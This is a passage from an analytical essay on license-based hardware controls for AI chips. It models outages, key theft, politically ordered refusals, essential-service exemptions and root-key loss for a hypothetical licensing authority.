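The first row follows from Petrie's count of two licenses a day, although he also advises licenses that last for days. The other rows show that the authority can choose license length separately from the reserve. O'Gara and colleagues list the right license size as an open question, since smaller licenses need more frequent renewals. An authority that wants both a two-week reserve and a quick halt is better off with daily licenses, which finish the halt on day 15 instead of day 44. A server can easily produce the million signatures a day this requires.

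With daily licenses, all the chips would stop within a day of each other if the outage lasted longer than the reserve, while 30-day licenses would let most of them continue. Daily licenses would also use up a chip's spare fuses within months, so they would need a rewritable counter in protected memory.

The delay matters because a developer can do a lot of computing in that time. With 30-day licenses and a 14-day reserve, the average chip runs for 29 days after the authority stops issuing. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at peak. If a developer with 100,000 of them averaged a third of that, it could do about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before its last chip stopped. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act treats 10<sup>25</sup> operations, an eighth of that total, as a sign that a model may pose a systemic risk. Daily licenses with the same reserve would halve the total.

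These licenses count cycles, so they would last longer than 44 days on chips that run only part of the time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a license could include an expiration date. Chips would then stop within 44 calendar days, but each would need a clock that its owner could not turn back. An expiration date would also prevent owners from stretching their licenses during an outage by switching off some of their chips.

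In Petrie's 2025 design, random nonces prevent chips from using stored licenses. A running block can request another license early and add it to its allowance, so a chip could build up a 14-day reserve, but it would lose that reserve at its next restart. If 1% of chips restarted each day for ordinary reasons, about 86,000 of the million chips would be disabled after nine days without the authority, however large their allowances had been.

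### The issuing key is stolen

Suppose a thief copies one batch's issuing key and sells licenses to owners of smuggled chips. Because each batch has its own key, as Petrie recommends, the thief cannot license the other 900,000 chips, though smugglers would probably start looking for chips from the affected batch.

The value of a forged license depends on the largest allowance a chip will accept. Petrie's 2024 design requires only that the allowance be reasonable. If a chip accepted 10<sup>18</sup> cycles, one forged license would run it for 21 years. *Resourced Authority* proposes a maximum, enforced on the accelerator itself, that no license can exceed. With a maximum of 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles and three license IDs per key, the thief could keep a smuggled chip running for about three months. The same maximum would apply to the authority's own licenses, so an owner preparing for a long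 outage would have to store several.

Recovery would take five steps:

1. The authority stops using the stolen key and moves the batch's signing to another site, in case the intruder is still in the first.
2. The officers hold an emergency meeting and use the root key to certify a new issuing key. Every chip that has been renewed on time has at least 14 days left, so they have two weeks.
3. The new key's license IDs start above the stolen key's range. Once a chip has used one of the new licenses, it rejects everything signed with the stolen key, including any forged license with a high number.
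4. Owners report the licenses their chips have used, and the authority compares them with its records to find forgeries.
5. The chipmaker decides whether to block the stolen key in new firmware. This would cancel genuine licenses that owners had stored, and smugglers would not install it. Letting the key's range run out may be the better choice.

Without the root key's limited certificates, the fifth step would be the only way to retire the key. The arrangement requires the authority to generate, certify, guard and destroy 40 issuing keys a year and to have ten signing servers on separate networks.

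An intruder who can use a key without copying it is easier to contain, because the authority can limit how many licenses its servers sign. Each batch needs about 3,300 licenses a day. If the servers refused to sign more than 4,000 a day, the intruder could obtain about 670 extra licenses a day without displacing genuine requests. Over 41 days, the time between DigiNotar's discovery of its break-in and the call from the Dutch government's response team, the intruder could obtain about 27,000 extra licenses. The limit would not stop a thief who had copied the key and signed licenses elsewhere.

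### The servers go down

If the signing servers failed for nine days, owners of the example authority's chips would lose nothing. After 20 days, 200,000 chips would be disabled.

The limit on signing would then slow the recovery. By that point two-thirds of the chips would have missed a renewal, and the rest would soon need one. At 4,000 licenses a day for each batch of 100,000, the last chips would wait 25 days for a license after the servers came back. The officers would need a way to raise the limit quickly, but an intruder might fake an emergency to persuade them to raise it. Requiring the same quorum as for the root key would make that deception harder.

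The authority would restart signing at a backup site, raise the limit, and serve the dark chips first, then those with the least time left. Owners of air-gapped chips could get their licenses on a drive, since a million 400-byte licenses take up less than half a gigabyte.

The restart would require many more signatures under the 2025 design, because a million dark chips would send a billion nonces. An authority with just enough capacity for Petrie's ordinary 23,000 signatures a second would need 12 hours to answer them, and one with four times that capacity would need three hours.

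Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one chip, already handles lost contact with a license server. Each machine gets a license from the server when it starts. If it later loses contact, it runs at full speed for seven days by default, then slows down until it gets a license. A machine that starts without a license runs at full speed for 20 minutes. If the server failed, all the licensed machines would therefore slow down at about the same time a week later, and any machine that restarted in the meantime would slow down almost at once, much like a chip built to Petrie's 2025 design.

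Customers can also run the license server in their own data centers, disconnected from Nvidia, and load the licenses by hand. They can pair two servers so that one takes over if the other fails. This arrangement works for Nvidia because it can rely partly on its customers' good faith. The check is in software, and for some uses, such as running ordinary PC applications on a GPU without virtual machines, only the license agreement enforces licensing, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. An authority worried about smuggling could not leave a stock of licenses with the people it was trying to restrain.

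### A reserve that someone else holds

The authority could instead deposit the next two licenses for every chip with an independent body, as ICANN stored its extra signatures in 2020. The depository would release them only in an outage. Owners could then survive outages 60 days longer without delaying a halt, because the depository's staff, unlike a chip, can find out why the authority has stopped issuing licenses.

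The depository would need a rule for deciding whether the authority's silence means an outage or a halt. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem of shared control, and the depository would face a version of it whenever the authority stopped responding. One solution is to treat silence as an outage and require the authority to sign an explicit order for a halt. Petrie made his chips stop by default because an "off" command might never reach them, but a depository has a known address and wants to receive the order.

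The deposited licenses would carry the same IDs as the ones the authority would have issued next, so an owner could not use both sets. But a thief or a bribed employee could hand out 60 days of licenses during a halt. For chips that use random nonces, the depository would need its own working issuing key, which could also be stolen.

### A government orders refusal for one country

Now suppose the government that hosts the authority orders it to refuse licenses to a country with 50,000 chips. Some supporters of licensing want this ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would renew licenses automatically in normal times but deny renewal to chips that had moved to a prohibited jurisdiction, had links to a disallowed actor or fell under new export controls.

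The country's chips would run normally for two weeks. About 1,700 would then stop each day until the last stopped on day 44. The authority's engineers would have nothing to repair. The authority could publish the order and its reasons on the first day, which would give owners two weeks to reach a court before any chip stopped. It could also keep issuing licenses during an appeal if the law allowed. Owners could shut down less important chips at once to save cycles for the rest. If the government withdrew the order, renewing all 50,000 licenses would take about a day and a half of the authority's normal output.

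Who holds the issuing keys matters more. Batch keys don't protect any country, because each batch contains chips in many countries and one authority holds all the keys. If each region's regulator held the issuing key for its own chips, a foreign government could not make that regulator refuse to issue licenses. The government could only press the root key's officers to stop certifying the region's keys. The region would already have certified keys covering at least the next 90 days, so with chip owners' license reserves, no chip would stop for at least 104 days.

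The drawback is that a regional regulator could license smuggled chips in its territory for the same period, if the chips accepted that region's key. Regional keys would also complicate moving or reselling chips, because each chip would need to accept its new region's key.

A depository would help the country only if it was willing to ignore the order. The authority could let each country hold the reserve for its own chips, which would postpone the first stoppage from day 14 to day 74, but would also postpone a justified halt by 60 days. The authority would have to choose between a depository that obeys every halt and one that can protect owners from an unjust halt.

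### Sparing essential services

Licensing could do less harm if some work could always continue, as Aarne and Petrie propose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which they wrote with two others, also suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. A chip that only counts clock cycles cannot distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, so the example authority would have to exempt particular chips, such as those that serve hospitals.

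Suppose the authority gave year-long licenses to 50,000 such chips, 5% of the total. After a halt, the average exempt chip would run for about 196 days. All the authority's chips could do about 37 million days of computing after a halt, up from 29 million without the exemption. Exempt chips would also be valuable for their owners to rent out. The authority could inspect 50,000 chips more easily than a million, but it would have to inspect them often.

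Different reserves for different owners might work better. The authority could give daily licenses and a two-day reserve to 400,000 chips in large training clusters, and leave the other 600,000 as they were. A halt would then stop the training clusters within three days. A three-day outage would also stop them, but a delayed training run would hurt fewer people than a lost hospital service. Each license covers a chip regardless of the task it runs, so a developer could respond by training on the chips with longer reserves.

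A licensing system could also slow chips down instead of stopping them. In a design by the think tank RAND that Ansari describes, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. Nvidia's virtual GPUs also slow down without a license, although under version 16 of the software, general computing stops altogether after 24 unlicensed hours.

A slowdown harms training more than everyday services. At a fifth of normal speed, a chatbot reply that usually takes 10 seconds would take 50, and a three-month training run would take 15 months. At 1%, the reply would take almost 17 minutes and the training run 25 years. Many services would therefore remain usable at a fifth of normal speed, but a million chips could still do as much work as 200,000 at full speed. At 1%, few services that people wait for would be worth running.

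Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways to slow Nvidia's A100 by degrees. Restricting parts of the chip's memory system to an eighth of normal cut performance by up to 80%, with very little added circuitry. Slowing one of the chip's caches, which hold frequently used data, made a model generate text 80% slower but hardly affected how fast it read a prompt. They object that a full shutdown also disables harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They simulated only running models, not training them, so their results don't show how well the method would restrain a developer. A slowdown triggered by a missing license would depend on the same keys and servers as a full shutdown.

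### The root key is destroyed

Finally, suppose a fire and a failed backup destroy the root key the day before the officers were due to certify the next quarter's issuing keys. No chips would stop that day, because the authority would still have certified keys for 90 days and chip owners would have at least 14 days of reserve. The first chips would stop working after 104 days and the last after 134.

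The certificates' lifetime involves the same tradeoff as the reserve. If each certificate lasted a year, the authority would have much longer to recover from losing the root key, but a stolen issuing key would keep smuggled chips running for a year.

If the authority had only one root key, the chipmaker would have to release firmware with a new public key, and owners would have to install it within those 104 days. If 1% of chips missed the update, 10,000 would stop working until their owners installed it. If the public root key was in the silicon, every chip would stop working permanently.

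If every chip already held the public half of a second root key, the fire would do almost no harm. The officers would go to the site that held the second key, certify new issuing keys and continue issuing the same licenses. A backup copy of the first key would work as well after a fire, but not after a theft, because the chips would have to stop accepting that key. With a second key, the authority could keep supplying honest owners with licenses while the chipmaker prepared firmware that rejected the first.

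With two root keys, however, a thief could attack whichever was less well guarded. Since the authority would need the second key only in an emergency, it could require more officers to take part in using it, as ICANN does for its backup. It could also store the second key in a different country, in a security module from another manufacturer.

The authority would need to practice all of this. ICANN discovered its jammed safe because it had a ceremony the next day, but a second root key might sit unused for years. Once a year, the officers could use that key to certify an issuing key for 1,000 test chips, which would also show whether the chips' firmware accepted the second root key. Once a quarter, the authority could switch off its main signing site for two days and work from the backup. Every chip would have 14 days of reserve, so even a failed drill would not stop any of them. A halt is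 harder to rehearse, but an owner could agree to let 100 chips run out of licenses so the authority could check that they stopped by day 44.

Drills also carry a risk, because every use of a root key takes it out of storage and gives an insider another opportunity to misuse it. On some chips, drills that involved restarting would also use up secret bits that cannot be replaced. Petrie's 2025 paper, for example, includes a type of block that uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each license reveals 50 of them. He allows for about 100 licenses in five years. Monthly renewals would use 60, leaving about 40 for all the power cuts, crashes, firmware updates and drills in that time.
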